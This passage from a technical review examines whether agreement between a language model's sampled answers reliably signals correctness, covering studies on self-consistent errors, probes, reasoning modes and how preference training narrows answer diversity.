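A model given both questions together can produce consistent numbers even if it has little information about the event. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes the same effect in Google's Gemma on questions about dice. Gemma's estimates also became more accurate, but the combined prompt encouraged reasoning before answering, which may explain some of the gain.

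Results may also conflict because testers ask their questions in different ways. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models on mutually exclusive and nested outcomes, while the other studies report high violation rates.

The result also depends on how testers extract the probability. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the negation violation for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.293 when the probability came from the model's first output token and 0.122 when the model stated a number.

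### Statements and their opposites

The same logic applies to factual claims. A complement pair consists of two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both contradicts itself. If it accepts only the false one, which is called a reversed pair, it is wrong but does not contradict itself.

Suppose a model accepts the false statement in 12 of 100 pairs, and in 7 of those it also accepts the true one. The test catches the 7 contradictions but misses the 5 reversed pairs, in which the model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use pairs of true and false statements to set a lower limit on the errors two models share. They point out that training a model to answer pairs consistently leaves almost only reversed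 pairs among its errors. As with training against misleading hints, the test then becomes less useful for finding mistakes.

Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, built a detector called MetaQA on this principle:

1. The model gives a short answer to a question.
2. It writes several sentences that restate the answer and several that contradict it.
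3. It judges separately whether each sentence is true, with "not sure" as an option.
4. The score rises when the model rejects a restatement or accepts a contradiction.

In one example, ChatGPT gave a false answer to a legal question and mostly repeated it when resampled. SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a suspicion score of 0.1, while MetaQA gave it the maximum of 1.0. Some of MetaQA's advantage may come from having the model evaluate its answer, which can reveal uncertainty even when its answers don't contradict one another.

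With Mistral 7B, MetaQA averaged an F1 score of 0.435 over three question sets, compared with 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, and both scores are poor. On HotpotQA, one of the three sets, 51% of Mistral's answers were wrong, so a detector that flagged every answer would score about 0.68 there.

### Rankings that go round in a circle

Developers often use one language model to compare other models' answers two at a time. If the judge ranks answer A above B and B above C, it should also rank A above C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that violations of this rule can make the resulting rankings unstable. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o produced fewer violations than Llama 3.1 8B.

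If a model's factual comparisons form a cycle, such as city A being larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A, at least one of them must be wrong. A cycle in quality rankings is weaker evidence of error, because human preferences sometimes form cycles too.

Passing the transitivity test is weak evidence that a judge's rankings are sound. A judge that picks at random in each of the three comparisons still avoids a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) 75% of the time. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is biased toward length, but it never produces a cycle because lengths have a fixed order.

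### Generating an item and then judging it

Many automated systems have a model check its own work. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests whether models apply a concept the same way when they produce work and when they check it. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The 12 tests covered 491 concepts. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In another, it lists examples of a concept, then judges whether they are all valid.

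Guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, so they adjusted each agreement rate a for the rate a₀ expected by chance:

adjusted agreement = (a − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.89 for generating a valid example of a concept, but −0.08 for giving a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then recognizing that the reasoning is incomplete.

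A model can fail the test either when it writes the reasoning or when it judges it. If a model is told to give incomplete reasoning but gives complete reasoning, then correctly judges it complete, the test still marks the model as inconsistent.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then tested whether consistency was related to how many of 215 physician-validated clinical mistakes a model reproduced. They measured the share of relevant mistakes that each model reproduced for each of 49 medical concepts. More consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. The coefficient was 1.116 on a log-odds scale, so if a model reproduces half of the mistakes, a 0.1 rise in its consistency score would correspond to an increase to about 53%.

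The analysis has 440 combinations of model and concept, but far fewer independent observations, because each model's other peculiarities can affect all of its results. It probably covers only nine models. Mancoridis and Hitzig say they left out Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and nine models with 49 concepts each would give 441 combinations.

This is too few models to support a firm conclusion. Even a correlation of 0.7 across ten models would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.92. Mancoridis and Hitzig report a p-value of 0.036 after allowing for similarities within each model and each concept. That value matches a normal distribution, which makes p-values too small with so few models. The usual correction, a t distribution, gives about 0.07.

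The result also depends heavily on the incomplete-reasoning test. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66), so a hospital can't use the score to identify risky topics.

The choice of mistakes may also have affected the comparison. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) reports that the collection's creators first tried each scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which are both among the ten models. If the creators favoured scenarios on which these two failed, the two models would look unusually vulnerable.

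The study is therefore weak evidence that consistency is associated with more clinical mistakes, and no evidence that consistency causes them. But it doesn't support the assumption that a more consistent model is safer, so a hospital shouldn't choose a model on that assumption.

### Stable errors with and without a contradiction

Contradiction checks can catch an error that a model repeats in every sample, if the error conflicts with another of the model's answers. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability in all five passes for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so resampling would have found almost nothing wrong. Yet on 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date, a bettor could have used its probabilities to guarantee a profit of at least 0.1% of the stake. Averaging the five passes reduced the incoherence only modestly. In Fluri and colleagues' paraphrase test, randomness accounted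 for less than 20% of strong violations.

If a model's false answers all fit together, these checks find nothing. In this invented example, the model treats Sydney as Australia's capital throughout:

| Check | The model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Sydney is the capital: true. Sydney is not the capital: false. | Pass |
| Reverse question | The country whose capital is Sydney: Australia. | Pass |
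| Partition | Sydney 0.97, Canberra 0.02, anywhere else 0.01. | Pass |
| Consequence | Parliament meets in the capital. Parliament meets in Sydney. | Pass |
| Transitivity | Australia's capital has more people than Ireland's, Ireland's has more than New Zealand's, and Australia's has more than New Zealand's. | Pass |
| Generating and judging | It writes "Sydney is a national capital" as a true sentence and then judges it true. | Pass |

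All these answers would be true if Sydney were the capital, and logic alone can't show that it isn't. Asking more questions would help only if the model answered one with a fact it has right, such as that parliament sits in Canberra. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent.

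## Wrong answers that a model repeats every time

How much self-consistent errors matter depends on how common they are and whether some signal other than disagreement can tell them apart from correct answers. Tan and colleagues measured both in open models from 2024. Later studies cover models that reason before answering and errors that appear under only some prompts.

### The definition and its settings

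Let r₀ be a model's answer to a question at temperature zero, and let r₁ to rₖ be k further answers sampled at a temperature above zero. The answer r₀ is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and

r₀ ≡ r₁ ≡ … ≡ rₖ

where ≡ means that two answers entail each other. Tan and colleagues, who use 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, call every other wrong answer an inconsistent error. Llama 3.1 70B marked the answers against a reference, and human reviewers disagreed with it on only 1 of 300.

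The low temperature makes errors look more stable. Suppose a single token decides between a false answer and a true one, and the false one has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, its probability rises to 0.988. The chance that fifteen samples all repeat the error is then 83%, compared with 21% at temperature 1. Some of the errors in this study would therefore have varied between samples at temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used.

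### Repeated errors and model size

Tan and colleagues tested nine models on questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Five were Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four were Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models gave far fewer wrong answers that changed between attempts (inconsistent errors), but the number of wrong answers they repeated every time (self-consistent errors) stayed about level or rose slightly.

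Resampling becomes less useful as models improve because a larger share of their remaining errors are self-consistent. Suppose a small model makes 400 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, while a larger model makes 100 of each. The larger model makes 60% fewer errors, but half of them are self-consistent, compared with a fifth for the small model. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, its overall AUROC is 0.80 for the small model and 0.67 for the larger one.

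Tan and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Faulty reference answers could also contribute. If a question set lists a wrong answer as correct, every good model will be marked wrong on that question in every sample, and the number of such cases won't fall as models get larger. The check on 300 answers tested the marking, but probably not the reference answers.

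### Why semantic entropy scores near chance

Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.46 on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ follows largely from the definition. Unanimous samples have zero entropy, so a self-consistent error can at best tie with a right answer. If s is the share of right answers with zero entropy, then

AUROC = s/2

which can't exceed 0.5. By this formula, a score of 0.46 means that about 92% of the right answers were unanimous. The lowest score in the study, 0.36 for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on SciQ, would mean about 73%. These scores therefore measure how stable the right answers were and carry no information about the wrong ones.

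Two of the eight published scores are above 0.5, at 0.52 and 0.54, so a few of the self-consistent errors must have had some entropy. This may be because the entropy and the labels were calculated from separate sets of ten and fifteen samples, and one set can include an answer that the other missed.

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) kept only the questions on which all of a model's samples had the same meaning. Semantic entropy was zero for both right and wrong answers, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5, no better than chance. The precision-recall scores imply that 44% of Qwen3 8B's unanimous answers were wrong on a Chinese question set and 25% on TriviaQA. For ERNIE 21B, a Baidu model, the shares were 23% and 14%.

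The near-chance score is therefore largely expected. Tan and colleagues' empirical findings are how common these errors are and how much worse other kinds of detector do on them.

### Other signals inside the model

Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so the amount of training data can't explain the gap between them. The last column of the table covers four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets. A probe is a small classifier that predicts errors from a model's internal activations.

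| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ: self-consistent, inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors, all models and question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46, 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.63, 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.63, 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.73, 0.91 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe plus a second model's activations | 0.83, 0.94 | 0.79–0.88 |
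| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.79, 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus a second model's activations | 0.87, 0.94 | 0.81–0.93 |

Unlike semantic entropy, the probes could in principle have detected both kinds of error equally well. Their lower scores on self-consistent errors suggest that these errors also resemble correct answers more than other errors do in the model's activations. A probe trained on different questions still had an AUROC of at least 0.69, so the activations contain some sign of these errors.

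The second model in the table is a verifier model, whose activations Tan and colleagues use to check the first model's answer. Their cross-model probe works in four steps:

1. The first model answers the question, and a probe on its activations gives an error score, s₁.
2. The verifier model reads the question and that answer, without writing anything.
3. A separate probe on the verifier's activations gives a second score, s₂.
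4. The final score is (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂, where λ is the weight between 0 and 1 that works best on a set of validation questions.

On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the AUROC by an average of 8 points when the probes were trained on the other question set and 6 points when trained on the same one. The method needs only one pass through the second model, but training the probes requires labelled answers.

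Tan and colleagues tried the method because different models rarely repeat the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large and probably knew many of the answers, so two equally capable models might share more errors.

Larger verifiers also improved the results more. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model family, while Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best value of λ was 1, so the smaller model's own activations added nothing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the verifier's greater knowledge.

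Ma and colleagues use the size of a model's raw token scores, which is lost when the scores are converted to probabilities for sampling. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 12 and 11. Their measure, semantic energy, averages the raw scores of the tokens in the answer, on the theory that these tend to be higher where the model has had more training. On the unanimous answers, semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.5 for semantic entropy. This is better than chance but too low to reliably tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

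Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a test based on how firmly an answer is embedded in the model. They suggest that a true fact has support from many training contexts, so small changes to the model hardly affect it, whereas a repeated error rests on brittle memorization. Their method adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question. It then compares the gradients with and without the noise, the gradient being the direction and size of the parameter change that would make the answer more likely. The suspicion score is

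S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

where g is the gradient for the original question, g′ is the gradient for the noisy one, and cos measures how closely their directions match. Liew and colleagues report that the method beats detectors based on entropy and on internal representations.

It may not catch the most persistent errors. The gradient shrinks toward zero as the answer's probability approaches 1, so S may be small for a near-certain answer whether or not it is true. A popular misconception may also have appeared in many training contexts, which on this theory would make it look like a fact.

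### High agreement on hard questions

Users of a consistency test need to know how often an answer is wrong when most samples agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The students drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. A model's answer to a question is the option it chose most often. GPT-4.1 mini has a range because three groups of students tested it.

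| Model | Wrong overall | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48–49% | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). This is only about 4 percentage points below the model's overall error rate, so high agreement was almost no evidence of a right answer. For GPT-4.1 mini, agreement was stronger evidence of a right answer, especially when the model reasoned before answering.

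Many of the errors recurred across students. On 28% of the questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement among the samples, but at most 30% of them correct. An average of 2.5 students tested each question, so "every student" often means only two or three.

Some of this agreement depended on the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer, judged by its content, stayed the same in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did for 35%. Reordering the options would therefore expose some of the errors that 50 identical prompts missed, but it would also flag some correct answers.

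The data have several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which version of each model they used. Some questions also seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer listed as correct. Ding repeated part of the comparison in May 2026 with known model versions from April 2025, using 48 questions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 81% of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 63%, although each model was right on 48%. This supports the finding that the larger model was more consistent without being more accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that its agreement was a worse guide to correctness than the smaller model's.

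A second limit is that GPT-4.1 is an old model without built-in reasoning, and the prompts behind the 48% figure didn't ask it to reason. Ding also tested three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. These numbers are uncertain because the way Ding queried the Claude models may have lowered their scores. Opus 4.7 got only 58% of the questions right, while in another 2026 study Qwen3 8B, a small open model, was right at least half the time on 66% of the full GPQA Diamond set.

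### Models that reason before answering

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, because a reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in training and size as well. Each model answered every question eight times.

For a question with n wrong answers, of which nₐ give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two of them match is

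C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If five of eight samples are wrong, and three of those name Sydney and two name Melbourne, C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. The table shows the average C with reasoning off and on. The first three benchmarks consist of open-answer mathematics problems, and the last two are multiple-choice.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B: off, on | Qwen3 32B: off, on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38, 0.51 | 0.30, 0.49 |
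| AIME | 0.14, 0.26 | 0.10, 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22, 0.25 | 0.16, 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60, 0.75 | 0.59, 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers to the same question matched each other more often with reasoning on. This may be because reasoning removes the easier errors and leaves a different set of questions. Althoubi checked this by keeping only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The result held in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left. The comparisons cover only two sizes of one model family, so they don't show that every reasoning model behaves this way.

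Reasoning also made errors much rarer. On average across the ten comparisons, the share of questions that models got wrong in more than half of samples fell from 37% to 14%. For Qwen3 8B on GPQA Diamond, it fell from 47% to 34%.

A rough calculation shows how these two effects combine. Suppose that, without reasoning, a model always gets the same 53% of questions right, and two wrong answers to the same question match 65% of the time. When two samples agree, they are then right 63% of the time. With reasoning, if accuracy is 66% and wrong answers match 77% of the time, samples that agree are right 72% of the time. Matching answers are more reliable with reasoning mainly because the model is more accurate. Their accuracy is only about 6 points higher than the model's overall accuracy, compared with 10 points without reasoning.

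On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, switching reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.87 to 0.81 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.89 to 0.83 for Qwen3 32B. Agreement remained a useful signal, and the decline didn't appear on every benchmark. Althoubi also tried weighting each sample's vote by confidence signals such as token probability and answer length. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

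Stronger reasoning models show a milder form of this problem on an easier test. Ku drew five samples from each of eight reasoning models on 1,037 law school admission questions and concluded that the best models usually repeat their errors in all five. The counts don't support this for GPT-5. Its first answer was wrong on 28 questions, and a majority vote corrected 18 of them, so it could have repeated at most 10 of those errors in all five samples. The vote corrected 14 of 25 wrong first answers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 of 30 for Claude Opus 4 and 9 of 30 for DeepSeek-R1.

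GPT-5's five answers were unanimous on 92.8% of the questions, or about 962. At most 10 of those can have been wrong, so its unanimous answers were at least 99% accurate. The contrast with GPT-4.1 on GPQA comes largely from the difficulty of the questions. A tester who finds that a model repeats its answers therefore also needs to know how often the model is right on similar questions.

The evidence for models of late 2026 is less direct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to state their confidence in each answer. The models often reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. After a provisional re-marking, about half of the remaining wrong answers in tests with buried evidence had a stated confidence above 80%. A model can state high confidence in an answer and still change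 it in the next sample, so these results don't show how many of the errors the models would repeat.

### Certain under one prompt and right under another

Some repeated errors exist only under a particular prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and the related study *HACK* looked for questions that a model reliably answers correctly under one prompt and confidently gets wrong under another. The procedure is:

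1. Show the model three worked examples and ask the question six times, once at temperature zero and five times at 0.5. If all six answers match the reference, treat the model as knowing the answer.
2. Ask again at temperature zero with one worked example and a different introduction, such as a pupil asking for help with a school project.
3. If the answer is now wrong, measure the model's certainty by the first token's probability, by the gap between the two likeliest tokens, or by semantic entropy.
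4. Count the error as high-certainty if it passes the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that new introductions to the prompt made models of 7 to 9 billion parameters wrongly answer between 4% and 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Even an instruction to be truthful could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

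Between 9% and 43% of these errors counted as high-certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. Measured by semantic entropy, the share for the version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions was 23% on TriviaQA and 31% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Under the first prompt, this model correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of one of the Harry Potter books. With the school-project introduction, it named J.K. Rowling instead. It gave the first token of the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, and the semantic entropy was almost zero.

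Resampling would rarely expose an error caused by a prompt's introduction, because every sample keeps that introduction. Asking once without it would probably produce a conflicting answer. A tester who keeps the introduction and rewords only the question might still miss the error.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models held the correct facts by adjusting the models' internal activations in a direction associated with true answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the models had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions they had never answered correctly. The difference suggests that separating the two kinds of error is meaningful, although most errors of both kinds remained.

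Some of the high-certainty errors may be correct answers. The software marked any answer that didn't match the reference as wrong, although *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* did some filtering for synonyms and similar spellings. Two of the six examples printed in that paper look correct. One model was asked for the measure of the number of species in an area and answered "species richness", the standard term in ecology, but the reference was "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the role in the 2018 series, but the reference named the actress from the 1960s original. A manual check of 40 errors for *HACK* found only one correct answer, but it didn't focus on high-certainty cases, where correct answers are more likely.

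These errors also make up a small part of the total. The base version of Mistral 7B reliably answered about 15,500 of 24,000 TriviaQA questions. Realistic introductions made it miss about 5% of those, and 11% to 18% of the misses counted as high-certainty, or roughly 85 to 140 questions. By comparison, it got about 7,650 questions wrong in all six attempts at the first step. It probably repeated the same wrong answer on some of those questions and gave different wrong answers on others.

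The two studies allow a rough estimate of how many errors a tester would expose by changing the introduction. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi et al.) compared the school-project introduction with a story about two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. Of the questions a model got wrong with at least one introduction, it got 30% to 50% wrong with both. If each introduction causes the same number of errors, 46% to 67% of the errors made with one also occur with the other, so trying both would expose the remaining 33% to 54%.

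High-certainty errors recurred across the two prompt introductions more often than chance would predict. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy, 7% to 27% of the questions with a high-certainty error under either introduction had one under both, compared with 3% to 11% for random sets of errors of the same size. A tester may need several different prompts to find the errors that persist when the introduction changes.

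This test favours rewording because Simhi and colleagues selected questions that the model could answer correctly under at least one prompt. This excludes errors that the model makes under every wording.

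## Why training and long answers hide errors from resampling

Resampling finds an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. Pretraining on large amounts of text can make a false answer the most probable one, and later training on people's preferences can make it even more probable. In a long answer, one false claim can also make further false claims more likely, because the model predicts each sentence from the ones before it.

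### What the training text makes likely

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. Its penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 95% of the passages that name Australia's capital say Sydney and 5% say Canberra. A model that gives Sydney a probability of q has an average loss of

−0.95 ln q − 0.05 ln(1 − q)

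Suppose 95% of the training text that names Australia's capital says "Sydney", and the model gives that answer with probability q. The training loss is lowest at q = 0.95, so training pushes the model to match the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is true. Ten independent samples will then all say "Sydney" about 60% of the time, and in those cases resampling will not reveal the error.

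A model can also learn to give a false answer from text that contains no errors. In most countries the largest city is the capital, so a model might name Sydney as Australia's capital without ever having read that it is. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of association on 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small models on half of the people and kept the rest for testing.

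The detectors included perplexity, entropy measures and a probe of the model's internal activations. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. Wang and colleagues also trained models to reply "I don't know" about people they had never seen. The models gave this reply less often when associations were stronger, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

The models' confidence was partly justified. If the unseen people follow the same rule, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time when ρ is 0.9, and wrong only for people who don't fit the pattern. Wang and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model in which 99% of the cases in one region follow the pattern. They proved that, under certain technical assumptions, a predictor that generalizes well becomes almost equally confident about every new case in that region, so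 no confidence threshold can pick out the 1% that break the pattern.

To look for the same effect in real models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, they drew ten answers to each SimpleQA question. They measured how closely Wikipedia associates the question with the model's most common answer:

J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

If 80 articles mention Australia, 60 mention Sydney and 40 mention both, then 100 mention at least one, and J is 40/100, or 0.4. The ten answers agreed more often when J was higher. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3 30B, most detectors were barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest associations. The rise in agreement is weak evidence on its own, because names also appear together when the fact that links them is true. The detectors' poor results are stronger evidence, because the detectors had to separate right answers from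 wrong ones.

### Preference training narrows the range of answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers and then on preferences between answers. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In theory, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's rating and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its old probabilities.

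Suppose a model says Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra 40%, and raters who don't know the answer give Sydney a rating 0.2 higher. Preference training with β = 0.1 then raises the probability of Sydney to 92%, and the chance that ten samples all say Sydney rises from 0.6% to 42%. If the raters had favoured Canberra by the same margin, the model would say Canberra 83% of the time. Preference training can therefore make either a right or a wrong answer more consistent.

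Liu (2026) measured this narrowing in *The Alignment Tax* by drawing ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions at a temperature of 1. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single cluster. On a subset of 200 questions, that share rose from 1.0% for Qwen3 14B after pretraining alone to 28.5% for the finished model, and the average number of clusters per question fell from 9.3 to 3.6.

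The share depends heavily on how the software groups the answers:

| Grouping method | Questions | Single cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pairs of adjacent characters | 790 | 40% |
| Similarity of numerical representations | 790 | 79% |
| Shared pairs of adjacent characters | 200 | 28.5% |
| Entailment, using three different classifiers | 200 | 6–9% |

Liu's main method, the first in the table, compares spelling rather than meaning, so it would rate "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" as similar because they share most of their character pairs. It may also put different wordings of the same answer in separate clusters, which would inflate the pretrained model's count of about nine. Semantic entropy normally uses entailment, which suggests that it would give no signal on 6% to 9% of these questions, rather than 40%. That may be an underestimate, because two answers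 with different supporting details rarely entail each other.

The limit on answer length also affected the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into one cluster. On 50 questions, that share was 32% with a 40-token limit and 8% with a 200-token limit.

One of Liu's robustness checks also contains an error. The main method treats two answers as alike if they share at least 40% of their character pairs. Liu reports that raising this threshold to 50% increased the single-cluster share from 40% to 55%. A stricter threshold can only split clusters, so either these figures or the description of the method must be wrong.

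The next table shows the single-cluster share and the average number of clusters at each stage of training, using character pairs and the same 200 questions.

| Finished model | After pretraining | After example answers | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.0%, 9.3 | Not published | 28.5%, 3.6 |
| Zephyr, built on Mistral 7B | 0%, 9.3 | 1.5%, 8.6 | 4.0%, 8.0 |
| Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0%, 9.5 | 0%, 9.0 | 0.5%, 9.3 |

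These numbers only weakly support Liu's claim that DPO is the main cause. In Zephyr, training on example answers reduced the average number of clusters about as much as DPO did. In Tülu 3, that average rose slightly during the last stage, which combined DPO with reinforcement learning. Zephyr's 4.0% is only eight questions, and Tülu's 0.5% is one. Qwen3 showed by far the largest drop, but no intermediate version has been published, so nobody outside its developer can tell which stage caused it. Two other finished models also varied, with shares of 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

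Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) provide better evidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which compares agreement between samples with accuracy. They drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where this share is 70%. They ran more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

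Nearly all the pretrained models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Many of the finished models were overconfident, so their samples agreed more often than their accuracy justified. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the pretrained version and the one trained only on example answers were better calibrated. Liu's Zephyr comparison used closely related models, so the two studies are less independent than they seem.

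Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining tends to remove mismatches between a model's confidence and its accuracy when they are easy to fix. For example, if the most common answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where it has a 70% share, the model could reduce its cross-entropy loss by making that answer less probable. Training on example answers uses the same loss, but preference training does not. Even a perfectly calibrated model repeats some errors, because the answers it gives 95% of the time are still wrong on one question in twenty.

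Two other studies also found that later training raises confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were and found that those trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than their pretrained versions. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three such pairs of models and found that instruction training raised confidence with little change in accuracy. It also made a model's explanations for its answers more alike.

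Developers could try to correct this during training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that a reward for correct answers gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers match. It proposes an extra reward for right answers that agree with the other samples and for wrong answers that disagree with them. If this works, resampling will detect more errors, but developers need to know the right answers to the training questions.

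*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead trains a model to prefer a varied set of answers to a repetitive one. The answers in the preferred set differ in wording but have the same meaning, so their variety alone would not raise semantic entropy, which does not count differences in wording.

### Signals that remain when every sample agrees

Ten samples may agree even though the model had a fair chance of saying something else. Token entropy can pick this up from the probabilities behind a single answer. The entropy at position t is

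Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The tester averages Hₜ over the whole answer. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that the model chose, while token entropy also takes account of the alternatives.

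On the TruthfulQA questions where all ten answers formed one cluster, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 in Liu's tests, while semantic entropy scored 0.5 by definition. Over all the questions, token entropy scored 0.599 and semantic entropy 0.548. These gains are small, and the labels are noisy. A 3-billion-parameter model judged whether each answer was right, and its labels matched those based on TruthfulQA's reference answers only 77% of the time. In half of the 24 question categories, token entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Token entropy did better on school arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.724, but counting the tokens in the answer scored 0.849.

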